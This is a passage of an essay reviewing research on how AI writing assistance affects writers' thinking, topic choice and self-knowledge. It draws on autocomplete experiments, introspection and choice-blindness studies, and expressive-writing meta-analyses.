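Bhat and colleagues didn't interview anyone who wrote without AI, which is an obvious weakness of the interviews. Participants could report that a suggestion had interrupted them, but they could only guess what they would have thought of without it.

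### What 1,291 writing sessions showed

Bhat and colleagues therefore also analysed logs from an earlier experiment with a similar set-up. After removing faulty records, they had 1,291 sessions: 462 people had written without AI, 423 with an assistant that favoured social media and 406 with one that criticised it.

On average, people with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but spent only about 7.5 percent less time on the task, around 249 seconds compared with 269 for people writing alone. The medians, which very heavy users of the assistant can't distort, are similar. The AI supplied 28 of 112 words, and the time saved was about 10 percent.

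Participants probably spent much of the missing time reading suggestions, which were on screen for about 110 seconds per session while the participant wasn't typing. People writing alone pause too, so Bhat and colleagues calculated how long suggestions would have been visible during the control group's pauses, and got 72 seconds. The difference of about 40 seconds is their minimum estimate of the time spent judging suggestions. The estimate is indirect, because the logs don't record what someone was thinking during a pause, but it fits what the interviewees said. Writers with suggestions were reviewing more and, most likely, planning less.

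To see whether the suggestions affected what people wrote about, the researchers used a language model to sort the text into 20 topics. The essays' topics closely followed those of the suggestions. "Addiction and distraction" accounted for 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the final text in the group that used it. Passages on this topic that participants had typed themselves made up 7.5 percent of their text, so they were adding their own sentences about addiction as well as accepting suggested ones.

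This held across topics. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on it in the essay, roughly 2 of them the writer's own. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that it appeared in the essay by 3.97, and the odds that the participant personally wrote something about it by 1.65. For example, if 20 percent of people would have written about loneliness without a suggestion, seeing one would raise the share whose essays mentioned it to about 50 percent, and the share who wrote something about it themselves to about 29 percent.

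These last figures probably overstate the AI's influence. The assistant based its suggestions on what the participant had already typed, so someone who had started a sentence about lonely teenagers would get suggestions about loneliness, but would probably have written more about it anyway. Comparing whole groups avoids most of this problem, because participants didn't choose which assistant they got. The group with the critical assistant devoted more of its text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone did, while the group with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. So the suggestions did change the topics of the finished essays, though it is less certain how much they changed the parts people wrote themselves.

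Bhat and colleagues also report that people with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics. They plotted every sentence on a map that places similar sentences close together. Text written with the critical assistant gathered on one side and text written with the favourable assistant on the other, while text written alone spread across the whole map. The researchers had told the assistants to take sides, so this result is to be expected. A more neutral assistant might not narrow people's ideas as much, although it would still have to suggest some topics before others.

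There are other reasons not to apply the numbers directly to people using AI today. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and better models might follow a writer's own line of thought more closely or offer ideas that are harder to turn down. The task lasted about four minutes and covered one public question. The assistant also interrupted people without being asked, whereas someone using a chatbot chooses when to consult it. Bhat and colleagues present their set-up as a deliberately strong version of reactive writing. It is mainly useful for showing how influence can get into a text that the writer feels is her own. A later section covers the experiments that measured whether people's opinions changed as well.

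### Fourie's case that a free draft ends the search too soon

Autocomplete interrupts a writer who has already begun, whereas a chatbot can produce the whole text before she has written anything. *Writing Is Not Thinking* (Fourie, 2026) gives the example of a historian with an archive and a document that the familiar explanation can't account for. She asks a model for a draft and gets a clear version of the familiar explanation. She can still edit it, but she is now improving someone else's account instead of building her own from the archive.

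Fourie distinguishes between two products of writing, the manuscript and the judgment its author will have next year. AI can improve the manuscript while weakening that judgment, depending on which tasks the author delegates and, in particular, on whether she has first put the problem into words herself.

He gives the case for delegation its due. Coordinating content, language and audience places a heavy load on working memory, and some people bear far more of it than others. A researcher writing in a second language might need three hours for a page that takes a native speaker one. Cheaper drafting also lets people try more versions of an argument. If a writer has B hours, and each version takes $c_v$ hours to produce and $c_s$ hours to check, she can examine

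$$n = \frac{B}{c_v + c_s}$$

versions. With 40 hours, seven to produce a version and one to check it, she gets through five. If AI cuts production to one hour, she gets through twenty. But checking still takes an hour each time, and someone who generates a hundred versions and reads three has gained very little.

Fourie predicts that many writers won't use the saving this way, because they can stop once AI gives them a finished draft. A writer who made no effort used to have a blank page, but with AI she has a plausible text that stands unless she replaces it. Replacing it is unpleasant right away, while the benefits come later, and people tend to give immediate discomfort too much weight.

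Suppose another attempt costs effort e and would bring a later improvement worth Δq. A patient writer makes the attempt if Δq is greater than e. A writer who discounts later benefits by a factor β, which is less than 1, makes it only if

$$\beta\,\Delta q > e$$

Suppose each attempt takes 1 unit of effort, the next three would bring improvements worth 3, 1.3 and 0.8, and β is 0.7. The patient writer makes two more attempts. The impatient writer values the second at only 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91, less than the effort it takes, so she stops after the first and misses an improvement she would, on reflection, have thought worth the trouble.

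Stopping early is often sensible when a draft is already good, especially for a routine memo. Fourie claims that people will stop earlier than they would think best if they were more patient. People who write alone get impatient too, but they have to make at least one attempt before they can stop, and by most accounts of how writing produces ideas, much of the thinking happens during that attempt.

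He also predicts that a writer who is unsure of her view may judge every alternative by how closely it resembles the AI's draft. Writing more versions won't help her much if she ranks them all with the same bias.

Fourie acknowledges that nobody has tested either prediction on scholars, so he relies on research from related fields. Across 58 studies, making an option the default shifted people's choices towards it by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In a separate experiment, engineers who saw an example design copied its flaws even after being warned about them. Defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences, so AI suggestions may have less effect on someone who knows what she wants to argue than on Ruth, who is writing because she doesn't know why she wants the job.

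Workers in Epoch AI's poll reported light editing, which is consistent with early stopping but can't confirm it. Participants in the reactive writing experiment spent nearly as long on their essays as people writing alone, so they didn't just accept the suggestions and stop. But the suggestions were short, and participants still had to put an essay together.

A deeper objection to Fourie comes from the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who argued in 1985 that writers discover the details of an argument, and often its flaws, by writing it out. This is close to Galbraith's view. If she is right, the effort of producing a version can't be separated from the effort of judging it, because the writer does some of the judging while she writes. Fourie accepts that writing forms ideas and concedes that he can't fully answer the objection. His calculation of how many versions someone can check applies best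 to routine text, such as the description of a settled method, and worst to an original argument.

Both recommend much the same practice of writing one's own account before getting help. Fourie, who used several AI models to draft and revise his own paper, would then let the model help with the language and offer criticism. He points out that this order might not protect people much. In an experiment on persuasive explanations of data, reasoning privately beforehand reduced the persuasion only slightly, and the reduction could have been due to chance. He also says that the costs he describes are small if people who start from an AI draft later write just as well without the tool as people who made their own attempt first, and are no more attached to the AI's framing.

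Students disagree about when in the writing process they can use AI and still protect their thinking. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) describes one group that used AI mainly in drafting and reviewing, to improve expression and clarity, while keeping control of the argument. Another group, more concerned with learning, used AI heavily at the start, to explore a topic and find information, and less as the writing advanced, because they thought they shouldn't delegate interpretation and voice. One said they would be ashamed to call themselves a writer if AI did the writing. These students may well have written every sentence themselves, but they consulted AI at the stage where, according to Fourie, it most influences how they frame the problem. Galbraith's theory, however, implies that they would still discover things while writing the sentences.

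### When writing with AI takes more thought

One study offers a more favourable picture, in which working with AI makes people think harder about their writing. Abram Anders of Iowa State University and Emily Dux Speltz of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University examined the reflections of 38 undergraduates from 22 majors who took a course on AI and writing in the autumn of 2023 or 2024. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2026 that the students came to see writing with AI as experimentation that depended on their own expertise and should strengthen their control over the work. Their effort moved from producing sentences to planning, evaluating, revising and deciding what to delegate.

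The course gave students a lot of help with this. In one exercise, they had to make a chatbot produce a convincing falsehood, complete with invented sources, so that they would stop treating fluent prose as a sign of accuracy. According to *New Study* (Anders), which describes an earlier paper on the course, students spent ten weeks on structured challenges before starting projects of their own. Each challenge took them through planning, repeated attempts and evaluation. One student project was an 85,000-word piece of interactive fiction.

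The study can't show that AI caused the extra thought. It had no comparison group, and students who spend a term planning and evaluating their work under instruction might report thinking harder whatever tool they used. The evidence is the students' own descriptions, written for a course that encouraged such reflection. Anders and Dux Speltz don't claim that the students became better writers, and they say further research has to establish whether the changes last. AI didn't always add to the work. Anders quotes one student who was pleased that a task that used to take hours now took minutes.

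Students who use AI without such a course report something closer to the opposite. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who trusted AI and used it routinely in their coursework reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand the material, even if they were experienced with AI. This is a correlation, so students who already disliked reflecting may have turned to AI more often. But it suggests that practice with the tools alone doesn't develop the habits Anders and Dux Speltz describe.

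The two findings are compatible, because supervising AI can take thought, while people who don't set out to supervise it can skip the thinking. What people think about also matters. One of the journalism students on the course found that ChatGPT ignored the rules for the opening of a news story. The student got more useful help after explaining those rules and asking for comments on an opening the student had already written, which took planning, knowledge and judgment. If Ruth spent an evening prompting a model to write a better paragraph about her job offer, she might think just as hard, but mostly about the paragraph rather than the offer.

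## How far putting thoughts into words improves self-knowledge

Ruth felt she had discovered something when she wrote "I want to stop asking permission." She may have, or she may only have found a satisfying explanation for a choice she was going to make anyway. Letting AI choose people's words can damage their introspection only if finding the words themselves helps them know their own minds, and several well-known experiments suggest that people's own words often mislead them. Effects on health and mood don't show whether a description of one's feelings is accurate, because it can be comforting and still wrong.

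### Reporting a state of mind or helping to make it

On the most intuitive account of introspection, people detect states that are already there, much as they detect a noise in the next room. The philosopher David Armstrong described it as the brain scanning itself. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple mechanism that copies a desire and attaches "I desire that" to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) explains that such accounts treat the state as independent of the person's judgment about it. On these accounts, Ruth was pleased during the phone call whether or not she noticed, so what she writes about it can be false.

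If this is right, Ruth loses nothing when a model words her feelings correctly, and she may understand them better. Someone who has been calling a feeling tiredness might recognise it as resentment as soon as a friend suggests the word. Ruth's view of her feelings becomes less accurate only when she accepts words that fit badly. She is most likely to accept words that are nearly right, such as "I am seeking greater autonomy".

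The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks that describing an emotion does more than report it. His *Self-interpreting animals* (online edition, 2012) presents human beings as creatures who interpret themselves. According to *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals*, he holds that emotions involve a sense of what matters, and that expressing them may change how people understand and feel about themselves. Suppose Ruth feels something heavy whenever she pictures her father's kitchen. If she calls it "guilt", she will treat the move as something she has to justify. If she calls it "grief", she may notice that he is getting old wherever she lives. Each word directs her attention to different facts, and the feeling can change as a result.

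Taylor doesn't think every description of a feeling is accurate, since people can deceive themselves. But if he is right that describing a feeling can change it, a model that suggests "guilt" to Ruth may help turn her vague unease into guilt, in which case the word will fit when she checks it against her feelings.

Daniel Dennett argued that a diner who names a dish from a menu commits herself to a more specific wish than she had a moment before. Victoria McGeer, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, compares a person saying what she is like to a driver saying where the car is going, because a driver, unlike a passenger, can make the statement true. If Ruth tells her brother in an email that she has always put her career first, she creates an expectation that she may live up to, even if a model wrote the sentence.

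Richard Moran's account builds on an observation by Gareth Evans. Someone who wonders whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about armies and treaties. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her mind to a question about the world. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of question about one's own mind. A theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", has an answer she must discover. She answers a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by weighing reasons and committing herself. *Replies to Critics* (Moran, 2007) describes someone considering whether to tell a friend what a reader said about his manuscript, and concluding that he doesn't want to. That conclusion is itself his desire, so he has nothing further to find out.

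On this account, the risk for Ruth is that she won't weigh the reasons herself. If she has already decided that independence matters more to her than living near her father, she loses nothing by letting a model phrase the decision. If she hasn't decided, and reads the draft to learn what she thinks, she is treating herself like another person whose mind she has to work out from evidence. She could also examine the draft's reasons and find them convincing, as she might if a friend had offered them, and then the belief would be hers no matter who wrote the sentence.

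Some participants in Bhat and colleagues' interviews asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, which is roughly what Moran describes. This is a good way for people to find out what they believe, but a poor way to find out what has motivated them so far, which is a theoretical question.

Moran grants that deliberation doesn't settle every attitude. Some beliefs can't be put into words, such as a sense of how one singer's performance compares with another's. People can also reason their way to a view and fail to act on it, like a manager who sincerely concludes that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones but keeps hiring people with domestic ones. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, adds that Evans barely explained why looking at the world should give people knowledge of their own beliefs. Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018) defends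 the rival view that self-knowledge rests on empirical grounds, even though believing and intending are things people do for reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that any one of these accounts covers all self-knowledge, and Ruth's case supports that. She can detect her dread of telling her father, partly shape it by naming it, and make up her mind about the job. The risk of borrowing words depends on which of these she is doing.

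### Explanations that sound right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) begin *Telling More Than We Can Know* with questions such as "Why did you take that job?" They argue that people usually answer such questions with a plausible theory rather than by observing what went on in their minds.

In their best-known study, which they presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

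In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. Learning the pair "ocean-moon", for example, was supposed to make them think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. The students could recall nearly all the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

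People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and cut a description of her messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, which suggests that both groups relied on a shared idea of what makes a story moving.

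Ruth's remark about the money could be an explanation of this kind. Her remark about asking permission could be one too, since a thoughtful person might say that about a job that would let her sign off her own designs. A language model would probably produce similar explanations because it has learned from an enormous number of human ones.

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their participants' reports. They also acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) call the pair's review of earlier research selective and argue that the data don't hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, which are cues that lead participants to respond as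 they think the experimenter expects. According to Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate.

Even if the stockings result holds, it may not be about introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper can be right that she prefers a pair without knowing why. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought people could know their attitudes with near certainty. The philosopher Peter Carruthers disagrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a shopper says "I thought this pair was softest" but never thought so, she has misreported her judgment as well as its cause.

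### When putting things into words makes them less clear

Benjamin Franklin advised his friend Joseph Priestley to divide a page into two columns, headed Pro and Con, and fill them in over three or four days, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Ruth's evening with the notebook is a shorter version of this method.

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that such analysis can worsen people's judgment. In their first study, 49 students gave their preferences among brands of strawberry jam. Those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. In the second, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did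 neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. For Ruth, the salary might be one of those wrong criteria, because it is much easier to write down than the tone of a phone call.

Later satisfaction is a better test of whether people know what they like than agreement with experts about jam, because people can disagree with experts without being wrong about their own tastes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that analysing one's reasons might lead to better-informed attitudes. But when they let students choose a poster to keep, those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later.

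Although these students did worse after putting more into words, a drafting tool that spared them the effort seems unlikely to have helped. Ruth's three bullet points contain only the reasons that were easy to state, and a model that expands them will make those reasons look more complete.

Words can also interfere with memories that aren't verbal, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery, waited 20 minutes, and had some of them describe the robber's face. 38 percent of those who had described him picked him out of a line-up of photographs, compared with 64 percent of those who hadn't.

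A large replication project in 2014 found that the effect depended on timing. In 31 laboratories, participants described the face right after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later. Describing the face lowered correct identifications by only about 4 percentage points. In 22 laboratories that delayed the description, as in the original experiment, the drop was about 16 points. The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. Because every line-up contained the robber, some of the effect may come from participants being more cautious about choosing anyone, rather than from worse memory.

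Verbal overshadowing, in which a rough description may displace a richer memory, might not affect feelings as it does faces, and a line-up can't test Ruth's account of her motives. If it does affect feelings, it could do so whether Ruth or a model wrote the description, so it is a reason to be careful about putting feelings into words in general.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They had begun one themselves. In experiments reported in 2005 and 2006, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then placed the chosen photograph in front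 of them and, on some trials, asked for their reasons. On a few of these trials, the experimenter had used a card trick to replace it with the face they had rejected.

Participants noticed only 28 percent of the switches, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. When they missed one, 13 percent of their explanations cited a specific feature that the face they had originally chosen didn't have. One man who had picked a dark-haired woman said he had picked the woman in front of him because he loved blondes. The researchers call this choice blindness. They also found no systematic differences in signs of confidence, emotion, detail or complexity between explanations from switched and ordinary trials.

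This similarity between the explanations is the most worrying result for anyone hoping to learn about themselves by writing. If people explain choices they never made as fluently as choices they did make, then fluency and confidence are poor evidence that an explanation is true.

People can miss changes to their answers on moral questions, as well as to preferences that may be too slight to remember, such as which of two strangers' faces they liked more. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of the answers people had just given about moral principles and current controversies. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had marked.

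People who miss a switch may still have had real reasons for their choice, and may have been able to recall them. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013, but had an interviewer first help some participants recall in detail how they had made their choice. Those participants noticed far more of the switches. Careful questioning seems to help people recall some of what they would otherwise lose, at least if it comes before they see the wrong face.

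These results also shouldn't be applied directly to AI because participants in choice blindness experiments defend something they believe they chose, whereas Ruth knows that a model wrote her draft. But she may soon forget, since Zindulka and colleagues' participants often mistook an AI's idea for their own about six days later.

### What the chooser knows and an observer doesn't

People's reports about themselves can also be quite accurate. In one experiment, participants judged whether two letters were in alphabetical order and then said how they had done it. Those who reported running through the alphabet took longer when they had more letters to run through, while those who said they just knew were fast however far apart the letters were.

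Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested something closer to Ruth's decision. American adults made 100 choices between imaginary rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers compared these ratings with the actual weights, which they estimated from the participants' choices.

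The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It was 0.86 when each participant saw a different set of choices, and 0.57 in a version with real films. Many people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the figures only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified their method, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

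A person could do well at this by watching her own behaviour. If she keeps choosing homes with large kitchens, she can infer that she cares about kitchens. To test for this, Morris and colleagues showed each of several hundred observers all of one participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. Participants' own reports still explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' guesses did for homes, and five times as much for films. The participants most likely had some direct knowledge of how they had chosen. This would have surprised most experts. Of 147 decision scientists who predicted the average correlation in the homes study, only three guessed as high as 0.80, and the average guess was 0.44.

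The researchers had told participants in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing, which people rarely do in daily life. Participants also answered on rating scales, so the study can't show that writing an explanation would have made them more accurate. It does show that people have information about their preferences that even a well-informed observer lacks. Participants' scores on questionnaires about self-reflection didn't reliably predict their accuracy, so feeling insightful isn't a reliable sign of having more of this information.

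### Whether borrowed words make matters worse

Nisbett and Wilson's work could suggest that delegation does little harm, because unaided introspection is so poor. This is reasonable for hidden causes, such as the effect of a pair of stockings' position on whether a shopper chooses it. If the writer and the model both rely on common-sense psychology, it hardly matters which of them explains the choice.

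It is a bad argument about what a person values. A model working from Ruth's three bullet points is like the observers in Morris and colleagues' experiment, but has less evidence, since they had a hundred choices to study. A model with access to years of her messages might do much better, and might notice patterns she has missed. But if people have direct knowledge of what they care about, Ruth has to supply that knowledge herself, either by writing or by correcting what the model wrote.

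For motives and mixed feelings, the evidence favours the opposite conclusion, though only indirectly: fluent wording from outside is riskier than clumsy introspection, because people readily defend reasons that were never theirs. People invent false reasons without any help from AI, as the man who loved blondes did, and a model adds a steady supply of plausible reasons. Even in people's own speech, fluency and confidence didn't separate real explanations from false ones, so Ruth can't rely on them to catch a model's mistakes. People also often fail to notice that AI has influenced them. Ruth takes the least risk when she has made up her mind and wants help with a letter, and the most when she hopes the draft will tell her why she wants the job.

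### How an experiment could test this

A direct test needs a measure of what people value that doesn't depend on what they say, and Morris and colleagues' method provides one. Researchers could have everyone make the same kind of choices, then randomly assign them to write their own explanation, edit one that a model drafted from their notes, answer a model's questions, or write nothing. Immediately afterward and again some weeks later, everyone would report how much weight they gave each factor, without the text in front of them. The group that writes nothing is needed to show whether putting thoughts into words improves self-knowledge at all.

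The error in a person's self-knowledge could be the average gap between the weights she reports, $r_i$, and the weights her choices imply, $w_i$, across $n$ attributes:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i - w_i|$$

Suppose Ruth's choices among many job offers imply weights of 0.2 for salary, 0.9 for independence and −0.6 for distance from her father, on a scale from −1 to 1. After an evening with the notebook, she reports 0.3, 0.8 and −0.5, so her average error is 0.1. After editing a model's draft, she reports 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2, so her average error is about 0.43. Average errors in the actual studies ranged from 0.12 to 0.21, so a gap that large would be easy to see. Some drafts should also contain a deliberate mistake, such as overstating the importance of salary, so that researchers can measure how often people correct it and how confident they are when they don't.

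Participants would also need to make a new set of choices afterwards. If Ruth reads a draft that overstates how much salary matters to her, says she cares more about salary, and keeps choosing as before, the draft has misled her about herself. If she starts choosing better-paid jobs, the draft has changed what she wants, as we would expect on Taylor's view. In that case, researchers who compared her report only with her later choices would conclude that she knew herself well and miss the draft's influence.

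Each existing experiment covers only part of this test. Morris and colleagues measured self-knowledge but didn't involve AI. Bhat and colleagues gave people AI text, as did Zindulka and colleagues, but neither team measured whether people understood their own motives. Even the full test would work only for preferences that show up in repeated choices. Ruth will accept or refuse this job once, so nobody can estimate three weights from her decision.

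## Writing about feelings, alone and with AI

Writing about feelings might help people even when what they write about themselves isn't accurate. If Ruth can't sleep, she might write about leaving her father and then sleep better, whatever she concludes. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied expressive writing as an intervention in which people write privately about emotional experiences, usually in several short sessions. Their explanations of why it might work differ on whether the writer has to find the words herself.

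### Four evenings in 1983

In *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, Pennebaker and Beall (1986) had 46 psychology students write for 15 minutes on each of four consecutive evenings. They randomly assigned some students to describe trivial things, such as their shoes. The others wrote about traumatic experiences from their own lives, with one group describing only their feelings, another only what had happened, and a third both. The students wrote alone, and the researchers promised not to link their names to the essays. Many wrote about very serious events, including one woman who had taught her brother to sail and whose brother then drowned on his first solo outing.

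The researchers asked about mood just before and after each session. At the end of the academic year, they counted each student's visits to the health centre for illness.

| What students wrote about | Change in negative mood after writing | Average illness visits before the study | Average illness visits after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial topics | −1.0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Feelings only | +1.7 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
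| Facts only | +0.6 | 0.27 | 1.45 |
| Facts and feelings | +3.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Students who wrote about both facts and feelings felt worst right after writing, yet they were the only group whose visits for illness didn't rise. Pennebaker and Beall took this as evidence against a simple venting theory, which predicts that people feel calmer or happier after expressing an emotion.

The researchers counted visits over about 11 weeks before the study and 26 weeks after it, so the longer period could account for some of the rise in the other groups. The groups were also small. The 11 people who wrote about facts and feelings made about six visits in total after the study, while each of the other groups made between 16 and 19. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), and Pennebaker and Beall called their findings promising rather than definitive.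 They had also told students after the last session that writing might improve health, which could have influenced who went to see a doctor.

### A small effect that varies

Most later researchers kept the basic design. According to *Emotional and physical health benefits of expressive writing* (Baikie and Wilhelm, 2005), participants usually write for three to five sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. Researchers ask them to explore their deepest thoughts and emotions about something important, ignore spelling and grammar, and keep writing until the time is up. A control group writes about something neutral. The early studies that Pennebaker (1997) reviewed measured antibody levels and university grades as well as distress and doctor visits.

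On average, expressive writing has a small effect. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis, the largest, combined 146 studies and found d = 0.15, according to *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018). At that size, someone who did expressive writing would be better off than someone who didn't in about 54 percent of random pairings. An early synthesis of 13 studies of healthy people had found d = 0.49, but two reviews published shortly before Frattaroli's found no effect on most outcomes.

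Newer reviews don't make the evidence much clearer. Reinhold and colleagues pooled 39 randomised trials in physically healthy adults without post-traumatic stress disorder and found no significant lasting effect on depressive symptoms. A 2023 meta-analysis by Guo of 31 trials and 4,012 people, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*, found that symptoms fell by about 0.12 standard deviations, but only after a delay. *How effective are expressive writing interventions for adolescents* gives a similar average, 0.127, for people aged 10 to 18. In *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, depressive and post-traumatic symptoms improved more consistently than anxiety did.

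More writing seems to help more. Frattaroli found larger effects with more sessions, longer sessions and more directive instructions, and Reinhold and colleagues found larger effects with more sessions and more specific topics. The largest average effect they cite, 0.81, comes from nine studies in which trained therapists used writing to treat post-traumatic stress disorder, a much stronger treatment than one evening of writing alone.

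These experiments also show that people's mood right after writing is a poor measure of whether writing helped. *Written emotional expression* (1998), the early synthesis of 13 studies, found that writing increased people's distress immediately afterwards, but the increase was unrelated to their later health. Most researchers studying emotional writing with AI have measured how people felt within minutes of finishing.

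### Whether the explanations require one's own words

Pennebaker and Beall thought that inhibition, the constant effort of hiding a painful experience, strains the body, and that people can stop making this effort once they confront the experience. On this account, the writer has to stop avoiding the subject, but it may not matter much who chooses the words, and she may not need words at all. In an experiment reported in *The Psychophysiology of Confession*, people who disclosed a lot sweated less both when they talked about a trauma and when they only thought about it, which the researchers took as a sign of less inhibition. Ruth might therefore get this benefit from telling a model something she had told nobody else, even if the model then wrote the paragraph. But people in the same experiment talked less when a silent listener sat behind a curtain, and Ruth might likewise hold back if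 she wondered who could read her chats.

Disclosure alone doesn't explain the 1983 results. Seven of the 11 students who wrote only facts chose a very personal subject that they had mostly kept to themselves, compared with six of the 11 who wrote about facts and feelings. Yet the facts-only group had no fewer illness visits than the students who described their shoes. As Greenberg, Wortman and Stone (1996) recount, researchers later added insight and making sense of the event to the explanation.

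People may benefit from organising an event into a story. Smyth and colleagues describe earlier research that counted words in people's essays. Writers whose health or grades improved tended to use few causal and insight words, such as "because" and "realise", at first and many by the last day. *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits* reports a related pattern in people recovering from heart attacks. This evidence is correlational, so people who were already recovering may have found it easier to explain what had happened.

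If writing helps because the writer makes a story, she probably has to make the connections herself, or at least work through connections that someone else suggests. A language model can put "because" into the first draft. The number of such words would then resemble that of someone who had improved, but researchers observed a change in how a person wrote about the same kind of experience over several days. A model that turned Ruth's three bullet points into a smooth account would do the part of the work that, under this explanation, matters.

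Expressive writing might also work through repeated exposure, as some treatments for anxiety do. Someone who keeps returning to a painful memory in a safe place may react to it less each time. In the 1983 experiment, blood pressure among students who wrote about facts and feelings rose after the first session but fell after later ones, as this theory would predict. Their mood reports fit the theory less well, because they felt worse after writing as the week went on. Exposure would also explain why more sessions help more, but so would story-making, because people may need several attempts to make sense of an event.

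Exposure depends more on time spent with the memory than on writing original prose. Ruth could find a model's account of her father's illness just as upsetting as her own. But if the model produced a reassuring paragraph in five seconds and she closed the laptop, she would have spent almost no time with the memory.

Naming emotions seems to be the mechanism that depends least on finding the word oneself, because a writer can recognise a feeling from a word a model suggests. On Taylor's view, though, the suggested word might also change the feeling. There is little evidence that naming explains the benefits of expressive writing. A textbook chapter, *Emotion Regulation*, shows that people who used a moderate number of negative emotion words reported the best physical health. It suggests that people who use very few may be suppressing their feelings and people who use very many may be ruminating.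 A model that added or removed such words would change the count without necessarily changing anything about the writer.

Reinhold and colleagues discuss three theories of how expressive writing works: inhibition, exposure and making sense of the event. They conclude from earlier reviews that no single theory fully explains its effects and that all three probably contribute. AI could therefore preserve some of the benefits while removing others, and a single well-being score wouldn't show which ones remained.

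### Gratitude writing with questions or suggested words

Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, compared scaffolding with co-writing in an exercise meant to make people feel better. They randomly assigned 401 people to write a thank-you letter or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. In each case, an AI asked some participants questions and suggested words to others. Everyone wrote for at least 15 minutes and answered the same well-being questions before and after.

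After 20 seconds without typing, the scaffolding assistant offered a question, such as how a friendship had influenced the writer's experience of a hobby. The co-writing assistant offered words after about one second. When someone began a letter to "Baba", it suggested "thank you for always being there for me."

On average, people in all four groups reported more life satisfaction, gratitude and positive feelings afterwards. They also felt more moved and inspired by other people's goodness. Life satisfaction rose modestly, by 0.8 to 2.2 points on a scale from 5 to 35. Negative feelings increased too, perhaps because writing about people one loves can bring up sadness.

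Positive feelings rose more with co-writing than with scaffolding. The balance of positive over negative feelings, scored from −24 to 24, improved by 0.8 to 1.6 points in the co-writing groups and didn't improve in the scaffolding groups. The difference is small, and the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

The cause is also unclear. The assistants differed in speed as well as in what they offered, and 16 percent of scaffolding participants who gave comments said theirs was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11 percent in co-writing. Some of the scaffolding group were writing with little or no support. Participants may also have felt happier with co-writing because it showed them a steady stream of warm sentences.

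Co-writing participants handed over little of the writing, accepting on average 12 percent of the suggestions they received for letters and 18 percent for reflections. One said they mostly ignored the suggested text but that it "spurred my thought process". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who let AI write the whole letter.

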